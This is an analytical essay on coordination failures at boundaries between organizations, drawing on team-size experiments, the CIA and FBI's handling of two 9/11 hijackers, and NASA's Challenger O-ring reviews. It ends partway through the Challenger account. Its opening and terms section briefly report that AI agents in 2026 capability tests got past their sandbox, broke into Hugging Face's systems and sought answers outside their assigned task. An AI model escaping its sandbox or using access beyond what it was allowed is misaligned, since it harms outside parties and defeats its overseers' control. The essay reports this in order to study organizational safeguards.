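# Organizational failures at agency and team boundaries, and their lessons for dividing AI risk work

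## How divided work lets a known risk go unhandled

In January 2000, officers of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) learned that Khalid al Mihdhar, whom they suspected of working for al Qaeda, held a valid US visa. According to *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), they neither put him on a watchlist nor told the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Twenty months later, he was one of the hijackers of 11 September 2001. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), an internal team and then incident responders at the company, which makes ChatGPT, saw AI programs getting past the limits of their training and testing environment between late May and early July 2026. On 11 July, after testing had resumed, such programs broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

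The two events have little else in common, but in both, people had a warning before the harm occurred. This kind of failure is a *boundary failure*, in which several groups have between them the knowledge or authority needed to prevent a harm but don't combine what they have. It differs from an accident nobody foresaw and from a gamble, in which one well-informed person with the power to stop decides to continue. More research can help prevent unforeseen accidents, and stricter rules can help prevent gambles, but neither helps much when one group knows about the risk and another has the power to act on it.

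### Why organizations divide work, and what has to cross the divide

*The team scaling fallacy* (Staats, Milkman and Fox, 2012) gives the usual reasons for dividing work: several people finish sooner than one, each can take the part that suits them, practice at a narrow task makes people better at it, and in many fields no single person knows enough to do the whole job. But people who divide work then have to keep each other informed. A group of *N* people contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so two people have one link to maintain, four have six, and twelve have sixty-six.

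Organizations keep that number down by putting people into groups and routing most communication between groups through an interface, such as a written report, a form, a weekly meeting, a liaison officer or a technical specification. Staats and colleagues suggest that work divided into modules with well-defined interfaces may lose much less to coordination. But somebody has to know in advance which interactions matter, and there may be no channel for reporting a risk that nobody had in mind when they divided the work.

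An interface has to carry information, assumptions and authority. Suppose a hospital laboratory finds a dangerously high potassium level in a patient's blood. The laboratory has to tell the ward the result and that it is urgent. It also has to state its assumptions, for instance that a nurse will draw a second sample in case the first was spoiled. If the ward staff think the laboratory has already repeated the test, nobody repeats it. And someone must know who may stop the drug that is causing the rise, since laboratory staff usually may not. The stated authority to take such an action is a *decision right*. The *owner* of a risk is the person or group that must follow it to its end, whoever else contributes.

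The 9/11 Commission also compared the US intelligence agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe medicines for a patient with no attending physician. One of its smaller examples shows how information can arrive without authority behind it. In December 1998 George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, wrote in a memorandum that the country was at war with al Qaeda and that he wanted no resources spared, at the CIA or in the other agencies. The head of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, thought the memorandum applied only to the CIA. CIA officials thought Tenet meant it for the other agencies, since the CIA was already doing all it could. Tenet could direct the other agencies but did not control their budgets, and the memorandum had little effect.

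An interface is more than paperwork. *Coordination*, an overview of research on the subject, points out that people have to communicate to set up and maintain even plans and standing procedures, which seem to spare them the need to talk. *Revisiting Relational Coordination* (Bolton, Logan and Gittell, 2021) reviews a theory that shared goals, shared knowledge and mutual respect make communication across boundaries more timely and accurate, and that good communication strengthens those relationships in turn. If that is right, two groups can have a good form to fill in and still fail to understand each other.

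### Coordination neglect

In *Coordination neglect*, Heath and Staudenmayer (2000) trace intelligent people's failure to connect divided work well to their untrained ideas about organizing. Any organization must split a task and then put the pieces back together, and they argue that people make mistakes at both stages.

When people divide a task, they think about how to split it and much less about how the parts will fit together, which Heath and Staudenmayer call *partition focus*. They also show *component focus*, improving one part of a tightly connected whole, typically by making it more specialized, as though the other parts needed no attention. To join the parts, people need to keep communicating, and they do too little of it. A person who knows something finds it hard to imagine not knowing it (psychologists call this the curse of knowledge) and so leaves out what the listener needs.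 The problem is worse between specialists in different fields, because the message also needs translating and the sender may not notice this.

A boundary failure does not require laziness or bad faith. The economist Nicolai Foss makes this point in *Coordination Problems in the Theory of the Firm* (2010), a short commentary on the paper. He complains that textbooks name coordination and motivation as the two problems of economic organization but give 95 per cent of the space to motivation, although highly motivated people often fail to coordinate. Inquiries into disasters also tend to start with motivation. They look for whoever did not care enough, and sometimes they find such a person, but there may not be one.

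*Object Salience in the Division of Labor*, a later working paper from the business school INSEAD, proposes that people dividing up a novel task tend to see and choose divisions by object (you build the wing, I build the tail) rather than by activity, and it examines this in assembly experiments. If so, a risk that arises from how the objects behave together would tend to fall outside everyone's share. *Suboptimal Assessment of Interunit Task Interdependence*, a field study of a global logistics support organization, compared how much units depended on one another with how much people there thought they did. The larger the error, the further the arrangements for linking the units were from the best ones, and the worse the units coordinated.

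### The team-size experiments

Staats and colleagues knew of no direct test of Heath and Staudenmayer's argument when they ran their own, which used Lego. In the first experiment, they randomly assigned business students to 34 teams of two and 33 teams of four, and each team had to copy a human figure made of 50 pieces. The teams could plan for up to half an hour, during which only one member at a time could look at the model. Then they built it from memory while being timed. If the result was wrong, one member went back for another look and reported to the rest. The task therefore had a small interface built into it, because team members had to learn from one another what each had seen.

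At another university, 178 students saw the instructions and a picture of the figure, and estimated how many person-minutes (one person working for one minute) an average team would need to build it, with a bonus for accuracy. Half estimated for teams of two and half for teams of four. In a second experiment, which used a 188-piece set, the 80 students who were about to do the building and 197 outsiders each estimated for both team sizes.

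| Average person-minutes | Teams of two | Teams of four |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: actual labour | 36.33 | 52.64 |
| First experiment: outsiders' estimate | 22.93 | 30.07 |
| Second experiment: actual labour | 72.39 | 111.50 |
| Second experiment: builders' own estimate | 34.07 | 42.83 |
| Second experiment: outsiders' estimate | 50.03 | 47.12 |

These figures measure total labour, not elapsed time. Dividing the first experiment's figures by team size gives about 18 minutes for pairs and 13 for teams of four, so the larger teams finished sooner but used 45 per cent more labour. In the second experiment, they used 54 per cent more. The estimators guessed too low throughout, and by more minutes for the larger teams, an error Staats and colleagues named the team scaling fallacy.

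The first experiment on its own is weak support. Outsiders underestimated the real labour by 37 per cent for pairs and 43 per cent for teams of four, a small difference. Staats and colleagues used a one-sided test on the gap in minutes, and a two-sided test would have missed the usual 5 per cent threshold. They also stopped the building at 30 minutes and recorded that time for the 20 teams that had not finished, so the true averages were higher, though leaving those teams out did not change which team size took more labour. They report 267 students, but 34 pairs and 33 teams of four make 200.

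The second experiment is more convincing. All the teams had time to finish, and the outsiders' shortfall rose from 31 per cent for pairs to 58 per cent for fours. On average, the outsiders expected four people to need slightly less total labour than two. About 84 per cent underestimated the ratio of labour between the two team sizes, as did 75 per cent of the students who were about to do the work themselves. When Staats and colleagues asked the outsiders for their reasoning, 107 of the 197 mentioned some benefit of a larger team and only 74 mentioned a cost. Those who mentioned benefits tended to make larger errors. This is only a correlation, but coordination neglect predicts it.

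They then studied 1,118 projects at a software company, where trained estimators had a financial stake in the accuracy of their estimates. An increase of one standard deviation in team size, about 18 people, was associated with an underestimate of labour about 3.5 percentage points greater. The company's estimates were, if anything, slightly too high overall, so the finding concerns the effect of team size rather than general optimism. This result is harder to interpret because managers may have added people to projects that were already in trouble, but the pattern was the same when they counted only the people on the team at a project's midpoint.

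These findings support one step in the explanation of how dividing work contributes to disasters, that the people who divide it allow too little labour for combining the parts. But Staats and colleagues measured labour, not lost warnings. A checker also compared their Lego teams' finished figures with a model and sent back any that were wrong, so an error such as a missing arm was easy to see. Groups dealing with a risk have no finished model to compare their work with. If a safety warning fails to pass from one department to another, both can go on thinking the work is complete.

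### Six mechanisms

The simplest failure at a boundary between groups is *information not passed on*. One group has a fact that another needs but does not send it, because a rule seems to forbid it, nobody asked, or the sender does not see its importance. Another failure is *structural secrecy*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term, from her study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, for the way division of labour, hierarchy and summarizing hide information without anyone intending it. People may report faithfully at every step, and the person at the top still receives a report that omits the worrying part.

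*Misclassification* means filing a problem under a category whose owners lack the knowledge, urgency or authority to deal with it. The 9/11 Commission reported a small instance from August 2001, when an FBI analyst asked the New York office to look for Mihdhar and labelled the request "Routine", which allowed 30 days for a reply. A group makes an *unchecked assumption* when its safety argument depends on an untested claim about another group's safeguard.

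*Diffusion of responsibility* is the tendency of each person or group to do less when others could also act. *Practical drift* is Scott Snook's term, from his study of a friendly-fire shootdown, for how each unit's daily practice slowly departs from the rules meant to coordinate the units. Each unit's habits make sense for its own work, and the mismatch shows only when the units have to rely on those rules to work together.

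One disaster can involve several of these failures, and they are not sharply distinct. It is still useful to separate them because a remedy for one can worsen another. For example, copying a warning to ten offices gets the information passed on, but it also gives each office a reason to assume that another is handling it.

### Terms from AI testing

An *agent* is an AI model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, so that it can pursue a task through many steps. A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do. Developers usually run these tests in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to keep the program being tested away from other systems. *Safeguards* are controls that restrain a model or its users, such as a filter that blocks help with computer intrusion. OpenAI switched some of these off in its 2026 tests because they can hide the full extent of what a model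 can do. *Alignment* is the work of keeping what AI systems try to do in line with what people intended. OpenAI's separate summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), described its agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Their task was to find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software, but they went looking for the answers elsewhere.

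## The CIA, the FBI and two hijackers before 9/11

Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi were two of the five men who hijacked American Airlines Flight 77, the plane that struck the Pentagon. They used their real names in the United States. In the twenty months before the attack, people at four US agencies held facts that together showed two suspected al Qaeda members entering the country.

### Kuala Lumpur, January 2000

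In late 1999, according to the 9/11 Commission (2004), analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) were studying communications linked to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. They learned that members of "an operational cadre" would travel to Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, in early January. They had three first names, Nawaf, Salem and Khalid. The NSA's database held enough to identify Nawaf as probably Nawaf al Hazmi, and the State Department had a record of issuing Hazmi a US visa in Jeddah at almost the same time as Khalid al Mihdhar's. But the NSA saw itself as a supplier to other agencies and "waited to be asked", according to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight*. Nobody at the CIA asked, so nobody had Hazmi's full name to check with the State Department.

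The CIA identified Khalid without that help. Its officers tracked him as he left Yemen and sent headquarters a photocopy of his Saudi passport, which contained the US visa. An FBI agent on loan to the CIA's unit on Osama bin Laden tried to pass this on to FBI headquarters, but a CIA desk officer told the agent not to. A few hours later, the same officer wrote a cable for CIA readers only, claiming that the FBI had received the visa documents. Anyone who read it had reason to think the FBI already knew. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Notes*, she later admitted that she had not sent the documents herself and could not say who had told her that someone else had. The Commission found no one who claimed to have sent them, and documents from the time contradict the cable.

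Mihdhar reached Kuala Lumpur on 5 January, and surveillance teams watched him meet other Arabs there. On 8 January he and two companions flew to Bangkok. CIA officers in Bangkok got the news too late to meet the flight, and the three men disappeared into the city. On 12 and 14 January the head of the bin Laden unit told his superiors that officers were still following them, perhaps because he did not know that the surveillance had failed. The FBI's leaders had heard about the Kuala Lumpur gathering but understood that the CIA was in charge and would tell them if a domestic angle arose. On 15 January Mihdhar and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles.

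In early March a cable from Bangkok reported that Hazmi had left for Los Angeles on 15 January, but it did not mention that Mihdhar had been on the same plane. The 9/11 Commission gives two slightly different accounts of the CIA's response. According to its chapter on hindsight, the CIA did not notice the cable. *The System Was Blinking Red* reports that several people in the bin Laden unit opened it and none acted. The second version is more likely, since it draws on an audit of the CIA's cable databases. By then the officer who had handled the case had moved on to other work, because desk officers in the unit did not follow a case from beginning to end as FBI agents did. Nobody put either man on TIPOFF, the State Department's watchlist of suspected terrorists, and nobody outside the CIA's Counterterrorist Center heard about the flight.

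### The chances of 2001

Mihdhar left California for Yemen in June 2000. This worried Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who was organizing the plot, because Mihdhar would have to enter the United States again. His return also gave the agencies another chance to catch him.

By January 2001 the FBI and the CIA were both investigating the bombing of the USS *Cole*, an American warship attacked in Yemen the previous October. An informant they shared looked at two photographs from Kuala Lumpur. He did not recognize Mihdhar, but he was 90 per cent certain that the other man was Khallad, a bin Laden aide who had helped direct the bombing. If he was right, Mihdhar had been with a man the FBI badly wanted to find. The FBI's main *Cole* investigators did not learn of the identification until after 11 September.

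No one appears to have hidden the identification from the FBI. The informant spoke almost no English, the FBI agent on the scene did not know his languages, and the CIA officer, who was the agent's friend, usually had too little time to translate. The agent may also have been out of the room copying documents when the informant made the identification. The CIA recorded it in internal operational reports that the FBI could not see. Tenet and Cofer Black, the head of the Counterterrorist Center, later told Congress that the FBI had access to the identification from the beginning. The 9/11 Commission, which had documents that the drafters of that testimony had lacked, concluded that this was wrong.

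In May a CIA official on loan to the FBI, whom the Commission calls John, and a colleague at the CIA reviewed the old cables, which included the information about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight. John concluded that "something bad was definitely up". But he was concerned with South-East Asia, and he did not check whether the men were in the United States or raise the possibility with his FBI counterpart. He later said that the CIA tended to play a "zone defense", in which each player guards an area, while the FBI played "man-to-man".

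John's review led to a meeting in New York on 11 June between FBI agents on the *Cole* case and analysts from both agencies. Jane, an FBI analyst, brought three of the Kuala Lumpur photographs. She knew that one showed Mihdhar, but not why anyone had followed him, and nobody had told her about the identification of Khallad. She had also found NSA reports about the gathering, but she did not share them because they carried a notice forbidding readers to share them with criminal investigators without permission from an office in the Justice Department. The reports linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility that the New York agents would have recognized from an earlier investigation.

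Dave, a CIA analyst at the same meeting, knew about the visa, Mihdhar's stated plan to visit New York, Hazmi's flight and Khallad. The agents asked why someone had taken the photographs and where the rest were. Dave volunteered nothing, and later told investigators he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Jane had assumed he would speak up if he knew the answers. Two days after the meeting, Mihdhar received a new US visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

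That summer John asked Mary, an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, to go through the Kuala Lumpur material again in her free time. She started on 24 July and found the visa the same day. On 21 August she found the March 2000 cable about Hazmi and immediately understood its significance. The next day an immigration official told her and Jane that Mihdhar had re-entered the country, and by 24 August both men were on TIPOFF.

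But consular officers and border inspectors used TIPOFF, and the two men were already in the country. The Federal Aviation Administration's no-fly list for airlines had twelve names. The long-time head of the agency's security division testified that he had never heard of TIPOFF until it came up at a 9/11 Commission hearing in January 2004. On 27 August 2001, three days after the watchlisting, Hazmi bought tickets for Flight 77. At the airport on 11 September, a computer program selected Mihdhar for extra scrutiny and an airline employee selected Hazmi, but the airline only had to hold their checked bags until they had boarded.

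### The wall

Meanwhile the FBI had begun to look for Mihdhar, but "the wall" kept out the people best able to find him. The wall was a set of barriers between intelligence work and criminal investigation that had developed over several years.

A 1978 law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), required a special court to approve surveillance of foreign powers and their agents inside the United States. To get a warrant, the FBI had to show that its target was such an agent, but not that anyone had committed a crime. Because police could have used these warrants to avoid the stricter rules for criminal ones, courts read the law as allowing surveillance only if its "primary purpose" was foreign intelligence. The Justice Department concluded that prosecutors could learn what the surveillance had found but could not direct it.

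In 1994 officials began to worry that prosecutors had become too closely involved in the case of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow. Ames might have escaped conviction if the judge had decided that the government had misused its FISA warrants. In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued formal procedures that required the FBI to share intelligence information with prosecutors and regulated how. They covered only sharing between the FBI and prosecutors, not between FBI agents.

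People misapplied the 1995 procedures almost immediately. The Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, which presented the FBI's applications to the FISA court, insisted that all information for prosecutors go through it, although the procedures gave it no such role. It threatened to stop presenting the FBI's applications if it could not control what was shared. The FBI's deputy director warned agents that too much sharing could be a career stopper. Agents came to believe that they could not share FISA information with criminal investigators, and then that they could not share any intelligence with them. According to the 9/11 Commission, separate reviews in 1999, 2000 and 2001 found that officials routinely ignored the intent of the procedures.

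The notice on the NSA's reports had a different origin. In December 1999 Reno approved surveillance of three Americans abroad, on condition that the results not go to criminal investigators without the office's consent. The NSA had trouble telling which of its reports drew on that surveillance, so it put the notice on everything it wrote about bin Laden. Reno's condition did not cover the reports on Mihdhar, but eighteen months later the notice on them kept Jane from discussing them in New York.

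On 28 August 2001 Jane sent New York her search request, which she had marked "Routine". One of the *Cole* agents who read it wanted to take part. Jane told him that the wall prevented this because he was a criminal investigator, and that he had to destroy his copy. After consulting an FBI lawyer, she wrote on 29 August that if Mihdhar was found, only intelligence agents could be present at an interview. The lawyer later denied giving that advice. Jane had not copied her in on the message, so the lawyer had no chance to correct it. The agent wrote back that "someday someone will die", but he did not take the matter to his supervisor.

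No law or procedure kept him out. The information about Mihdhar had not come from FISA surveillance, and the 1995 procedures did not govern sharing between agents. The NSA had cleared its material for sharing with the criminal agents on 28 August, the day before Jane's message. She had asked for that clearance, but only for the *Cole* investigation, because she still believed the criminal agents could not join the search.

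The job went instead to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He started within a few days and checked local criminal and driving records and the hotel Mihdhar had named on his entry form. On 11 September he asked the Los Angeles office for help.

One reason for caution about the 9/11 Commission's verdict on the wall is that Jamie Gorelick, one of the commissioners, had overseen the group that wrote the 1995 procedures. John Ashcroft, the attorney general in 2001, blamed those procedures and an earlier memorandum of hers for the trouble that August. But the Commission's answer to him rests on the source of the Mihdhar material and the date of the NSA's clearance, and neither depends on Gorelick's impartiality.

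It would still be unfair to blame everything on Jane's mistake. The FISA court had itself begun to police information sharing and had banned one FBI supervisor from appearing before it, and neither Reno nor Ashcroft had settled the disagreements inside the Justice Department. An analyst in doubt was much more likely to get into trouble for sharing too much than for sharing too little.

### What "failure to share" leaves out

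People withheld some of the information in this case. The desk officer stopped the visa message, Dave kept quiet, and Jane held back the NSA reports. Clearer permission to share, and some penalty for not sharing, might have changed all three decisions.

The NSA would have looked up Hazmi's surname if anyone had asked, but nobody at the CIA realized there was something to ask for. Similarly, the agents in New York could ask about the photographs in front of them but not about a visa they had never heard of. Permission to share doesn't help people in that position, because someone first has to know enough about both organizations to see that there is a question to ask.

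The agencies had tried to provide such people by lending staff to each other, and this partly worked. In January 2000, an FBI agent at the CIA saw the importance of the visa but could not overrule a desk officer. In May 2001, a CIA official at the FBI read both of the crucial cables, but was thinking about Malaysia. An FBI analyst at the CIA put the story together that August, though she was doing the work in her spare time.

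No one person was in charge of the case. When the 9/11 Commission asked who had been responsible for managing it, James Pavitt, the CIA's head of operations, stressed that everyone involved was responsible. He added that whichever field office was tracking the suspects at a given moment had particular responsibility, and that the Counterterrorist Center was supposed to manage the whole effort. The director of the bin Laden unit at the time did not think it was his job to say what should be done. The search for the men lapsed after Bangkok without anyone deciding to end it, and no one was responsible for noticing that it had stopped. There is no evidence that, even in August 2001, anyone discussed the search in substance with officials above the level of deputy section chief at the FBI.

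The 9/11 Commission's *How to Do It?*, the chapter that proposes a National Counterterrorism Center, treats this lack of management as the basic fault. It describes "watchlisting", "information sharing" and "connecting the dots" as labels for "the symptoms, not the disease". In each missed opportunity, no one was firmly in charge, with the power to draw on intelligence from any agency, assign tasks across agencies, check that they were done, and take obstacles to someone who could remove them. The Commission also distinguishes cooperation, in which one agency defines the problem and asks others for help, from joint action, in which people from the different agencies define it together from the start.

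Two other episodes from August 2001 support this diagnosis. On 23 August Tenet received a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". It concerned Zacarias Moussaoui, a Frenchman who knew little about flying but had been taking lessons on a Boeing 747 simulator in Minnesota. Immigration officers working with the FBI had arrested him. The information had reached Tenet, the CIA's director, within eight days of the FBI opening its investigation. But he saw Moussaoui as the FBI's case and did not discuss him with anyone at the FBI or the White House.

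The CIA had also misclassified Khalid Sheikh Mohammed. Because he was under indictment for an earlier plot, it had assigned his case to a branch that hunted fugitives and did no analysis, and no unit had the job of working out what new reports about him meant. In June 2001 the CIA received a report that he was recruiting people to travel to the United States, and on 28 August it received another that gave his nickname as Mukhtar, a name analysts had been puzzling over since April.

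The same badly organized government had shared information freely in December 1999, which counts against the diagnosis. It was expecting attacks around the millennium, and customs officers had just caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border. FBI officials briefed the White House in person, and intelligence reached local police departments that had never seen any before. This suggests that fear and publicity can make up for poor structure, at least for a few weeks. But the desk officer stopped the visa message in January 2000, before that alert had died down, so the urgency at the top had not changed how she handled the message. The director of the bin Laden unit thought his overworked staff had perhaps let up once the tension passed.

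### Could the agencies have stopped the attacks?

The 9/11 Commission did not think that watchlisting the two men would by itself have been likely to prevent the attacks. Al Qaeda had coped when other operatives failed to get into the country, and neither man was a pilot. But the Commission also believed that detaining them in August 2001 could have derailed the plan. The two views are compatible. If border officers had turned Mihdhar and Hazmi away in January 2000, al Qaeda would have had twenty months to replace them, whereas an arrest at the end of August 2001 would have left it about two weeks, with two of its men in custody.

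Many FBI witnesses told the Commission that even if they had found Mihdhar, they could only have followed him onto the plane. The Commission disagreed, because the government could have held both men for immigration violations or as material witnesses to the *Cole* bombing.

Finding the two hijackers would still have taken luck, even though they had California driving licences in their own names and Hazmi had a registered car and a listing in the San Diego telephone directory. The 9/11 Commission thought the best hope in the time available was a nationwide police alert combined with a media campaign, which might have disrupted the plot even without an arrest. Ramzi Binalshibh, one of the plotters, told interrogators that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed would have cancelled the attacks if he had known about Moussaoui's arrest, but a prisoner's statement under interrogation is weak evidence. The FBI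 would have considered a public campaign only if it had believed an attack was imminent, and nobody there did.

In her 2007 book *Spying Blind*, the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that the CIA and the FBI had failed to adapt to terrorism after the Cold War, and that their structures, cultures and incentives explain the missed chances better than individual failings do. The Commission's evidence fits this fairly well. In 2000 the FBI's head of counterterrorism, Dale Watson, presented a plan to bring the bureau up to its "maximum feasible capacity" by 2005. Field managers told him they lacked the analysts, linguists and technical experts to carry it out, and a year later almost every field office was still below the standard. Zegart's argument explains why different people made similar mistakes over twenty months. It explains any single lapse less well, since a different desk officer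 might well have allowed the visa message to be sent.

Richard Betts, also a political scientist, and Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the Counterterrorist Center, are more sceptical that better organization would have helped. Betts had argued since the 1970s that some intelligence failures are inevitable, because the evidence is ambiguous until events show which parts mattered. Pillar has criticized the Commission for making events seem tidier than they were. The Commission itself quoted Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of Pearl Harbor, who wrote that before the event a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". Black remembered the Kuala Lumpur operation as one among many, "considered interesting, but not heavy water yet".

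There is a good case that the agencies could not have been expected to foresee the attacks, because most of the warnings in the summer of 2001 pointed overseas and few gave a time, a place or a method. The case is weaker for how they handled Mihdhar and Hazmi. The Commission's *Staff Statement 2* points out that al Qaeda was the country's top national security priority in January 2000, and that analysts rated the sources on these men among the best they had. The agencies also didn't need to predict the plot to put a suspected al Qaeda member with a US visa on a watchlist. Mary understood the March 2000 cable as soon as she found it, three weeks before the attacks. However, she already knew about the *Cole* bombing and the summer's warnings, neither of which had happened when others opened the cable in March 2000.

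## Structural secrecy in the decision to launch Challenger

The CIA officers who knew about Mihdhar's visa had no set occasion when they had to tell the FBI about it, but NASA required the people responsible for each part of the space shuttle to report on it at a series of formal reviews before every flight. Engineers had been finding damage to the seals of the booster rockets since 1981 and had discussed it at those reviews since 1984. On 28 January 1986 one of the seals failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

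The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, found that the officials who approved the launch did not know the recent history of the seals or that engineers had argued the night before against launching. The Commission thought the officials would very probably have waited if they had known all the facts.

### The joint and its O-rings

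Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the pad. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built their motors for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each motor was a steel tube in four segments, which workers stacked at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. The segments met at *field joints*, where a tongue on one segment fitted into a groove on the next and two rubber O-rings around the rocket sealed the gap. Putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel. The designers expected the pressure at ignition to push the primary ring into the gap and seal it almost at once, with the secondary ring as a backup.

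A 1977 test showed that pressure bent the joint open, though the designers had expected it to close. The secondary ring could then lose contact with the metal, and both rings had to spring back within a fraction of a second to follow the moving gap. Rubber does this badly when cold. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared using a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In bench tests in 1985, according to the Rogers Commission, an O-ring at 100°F stayed in contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had still not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

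Marshall's own engineers were the first to object, in two memos written in 1978 and 1979. One warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure", and the other called Thiokol's position on the joint completely unacceptable. The Commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

### A summary of a summary

NASA numbered the levels of shuttle management from the top. Thiokol and the other contractors were Level IV and certified their hardware in writing. The project managers at the NASA centres were Level III. Lawrence Mulloy managed the booster project at Marshall and reported to Stanley Reinartz. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager in Houston, was Level II, and Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight in Washington, was Level I. The review process ended with the Level I Flight Readiness Review, about two weeks before launch.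 By then the booster team had usually briefed several boards within Marshall.

The specialists' knowledge had to fit into less time at each step, because each higher board was responsible for more hardware. The damage from flight 51-C shows what this did to one finding. The shuttle flew on 24 January 1985, after a severe cold spell, with the O-rings at 53°F, the lowest temperature up to then. Thiokol's engineers found that hot gas had blown past the primary ring in two field joints. In one of them, blackened grease covered 110 degrees of the circle, and for the first time the heat had affected a secondary ring. On 31 January Mulloy sent an urgent message asking for a review of every case of O-ring erosion so far. An appendix to the Rogers Commission's report follows the finding through the reviews for the next planned mission, 51-E:

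| Date in 1985 | Who received the briefing | What the presenters covered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Marshall's motor office | A first look at the field joints, before anyone had taken the nozzles apart |
| 8 February | Mulloy's booster board | 26 charts, including the conclusion that cold made gas leakage more likely |
| 12 February | Marshall's shuttle projects office | A slightly shorter version that kept the point about cold |
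| 14 February | Marshall's centre board | One chart, without detail |
| 21 February | Level I | Two charts, with no mention of temperature |

The reasons given to Level I for accepting the damage were limited exposure and "redundancy", meaning the backup ring. NASA had officially stopped counting on that ring two years earlier. NASA then canceled 51-E because of problems with the cargo, and nobody returned to 51-C in the reviews for the next shuttle to fly. Engineers later found that gas had also leaked in 51-C's nozzle joints, and they told Mulloy on 8 April, but nobody raised the finding at the Level I review two weeks later.

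Nobody had to lie for the temperature finding to be left out. Mulloy had asked for the full history himself, and he shortened it for his superiors, as presenters did before every flight. He may have had little reason to expect such cold again, since Thiokol's engineers had described the weather as the worst temperature change in Florida's history.

### How the paperwork removed doubt

NASA called a part *Criticality 1* if its failure alone could destroy the shuttle, and *1R* if it had a backup. In December 1982, Marshall officially moved the joint from 1R to 1, so NASA needed a waiver to keep using it. An official at headquarters signed one in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. The waiver did little to mark the joint as unusual, because every Criticality 1 part needed one. Mulloy and other managers still believed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.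 Most problem reports also still listed the joint as 1R, and the Rogers Commission found that label in Marshall's tracking system five weeks after the accident.

In June 1985 engineers took apart a nozzle joint from flight 51-B, where the motor case met the exhaust nozzle. The primary ring had never sealed, and gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, although the most recent prediction of the worst possible erosion was 0.070 inches. Mulloy imposed a *launch constraint*, a formal notice of a problem serious enough to justify not launching, and then waived it for every flight up to and including Challenger's last. NASA's rules required him to report such constraints to Level II, but neither Aldrich nor Moore heard of it. The Rogers Commission found no mention of the constraint or the waivers in any briefing for a readiness review.

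Level I heard about the damage on 2 July, when Mulloy presented it as a closed problem. He blamed a weak leak check, in which workers pumped air between the rings to see whether they held, and proposed raising the pressure from 100 to 200 pounds per square inch. But the air also blew holes in the putty, which gave hot gas a path to the rings. The nozzle joints had some damage or leakage on 12 per cent of flights at the original 50 pounds, 56 per cent at 100 pounds and 88 per cent at 200. Engineers at Thiokol and Marshall knew about the holes, but no one told Moore, who left the review thinking that higher pressure would reduce or end the erosion.

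By late 1985 Mulloy was telling Level I that O-ring damage was within previously accepted experience. Because Marshall did not log the erosion as an anomaly, Aldrich's office received none of the reports an anomaly would have triggered. In 1983, under his predecessor, the office had also shortened the list of problems that Level III had to report, dropping flight safety problems from it.

In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although a task force was still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, said Marshall's director of engineering wanted old problems cleared. When Rogers asked why he would close it then, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he rejected the request. But on 18 December the system's staff recorded that they had received the contractor's closure,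 and on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, they marked the problem as closed. Mulloy called this an error and said it was why the problem was not raised as an open constraint in the readiness reviews for Challenger's flight. But those reviews had ended by 15 January, so only the December entry could have had that effect.

Safety staff might have noticed the pattern. At Marshall, the director of the safety and quality office reported to the head of science and engineering, who oversaw development of the hardware the office was meant to check. The Rogers Commission reported that the chief engineer at headquarters had a staff of 20, of whom one spent a quarter of his time on shuttle reliability and quality and another spent a tenth. Nobody analysed the trend in O-ring damage. Wiley Bunn, who directed Marshall's office, said afterwards that it "just jumps off the page at you" when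 the data are properly assembled.

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, forecasters predicted temperatures in the low twenties overnight and about 26°F at launch. Lawrence Wear, who managed the motor project at Marshall, asked a Thiokol manager whether the company had any concerns about the cold, and the question reached the engineers in Utah. At 5:45 p.m. Florida time, they held a first conference call with Marshall's managers. Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay. He advised Reinartz to bring Marshall's director, William Lucas, into the next call and to alert Aldrich. Reinartz thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into. He told Lucas about the concern and the planned call but did not include him in it, and he did not alert Aldrich.

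The main conference between Utah, Alabama and Florida began at 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers went through their charts, and Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, gave their recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

Fifty-three degrees was the temperature of the coldest launch so far, which also had the worst gas leakage. The engineers had not calculated a limit. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also leaked past O-rings on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leakage at 53°F had been much heavier, but when asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Thiokol had also fired test motors at 40, 45 and 49°F without damaging the rings, though workers could smooth the putty before firing a motor on a test stand. Mulloy knew of two other tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F in a laboratory device.

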